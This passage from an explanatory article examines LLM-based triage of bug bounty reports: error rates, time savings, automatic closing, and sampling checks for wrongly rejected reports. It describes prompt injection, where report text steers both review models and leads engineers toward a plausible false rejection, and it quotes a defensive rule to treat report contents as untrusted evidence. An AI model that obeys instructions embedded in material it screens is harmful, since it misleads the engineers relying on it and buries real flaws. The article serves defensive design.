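The second Claude review is a weaker defence. It starts without the first analysis but reads the same report, so text that steers one review may steer both. Splunk's system has a similar limit. Nitu's rules require the model to treat everything in a report as untrusted evidence and never as an instruction, but it can fail to do so, just as an email assistant can follow instructions in a hostile email. Denying the model access to passwords and outgoing messages still offers protection when this happens.

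A manipulated analysis can also fool the engineer who reads the internal comment. It may give a plausible reason for rejecting a real flaw, and an engineer with 40 comments to read may accept it. The comment should link to the original report and raw logs, and the engineer should check those before closing any serious report.

### Time saved and valid reports lost

Elastic estimates that a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report. At that rate, 1,390 reports would take 695 to 1,390 hours, while screening them at $2 each would cost $2,780. If an engineer then spent ten minutes on each comment, the work would take about 230 hours, a third or less of the time needed without screening.

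Suppose a program receives 1,000 reports, of which 150 are valid, and its system has the error rates that Zheng and colleagues measured for GPT-5 with past examples. The system would reject about 728 of the 850 invalid reports and 16 of the valid ones, leaving triagers 256 to examine closely. If triagers also skimmed the 744 rejected reports, they might find some of the 16. If the system closed those reports automatically, the program would probably learn of its mistakes only when researchers complained.

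HackerOne's AI agents already close some reports automatically. Lee says they handle close to half of all report volume, closing clear spam, duplicates and reports classed as "informative" or "not applicable". He says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions, but gives no error counts. If a researcher comments on an automatically closed report, a person reviews it. The customer can also reopen it. Elastic says it isn't comfortable letting AI close reports without a person. But its system receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI passes on, and Elastic doesn't describe what happens to the rest.

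Programs can reasonably close advertising, empty reports and exact copies automatically. Doing the same with reports of language model flaws is much riskier, because similarly worded reports may describe different flaws and a real flaw may not appear in a single test. Anthropic mistakenly closed Rehberger's report as out of scope, and a screening model told to reject "model safety issues" could quickly repeat that mistake with every similar report.

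A wrong "not applicable" can also harm the researcher by lowering their Signal and shutting them out of programs such as Node.js. The right to appeal helps, but newcomers may not know that a comment will bring in a person, and they may take their next finding elsewhere.

Nitu's system sensibly requires positive proof before it calls a report a duplicate or a false positive, and otherwise leaves the case open. For a prompt injection, that proof could be a set number of failed runs under the reported conditions and logs that show no leak. An AI bounty program could let software close reports that meet this standard, but require a person to decide any claim that an attacker can reach another user's data.

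A program can estimate how often its screening model rejects valid reports by having engineers triage a random sample of rejected reports from scratch, without seeing the model's recommendation. If they find no valid report among 100, the upper limit on the share of wrong rejections is about 3%. That could still mean 150 valid reports lost in every 5,000 rejections, so a large platform would need a bigger sample. It would also need to repeat the check whenever it changes the screening model or its rules.
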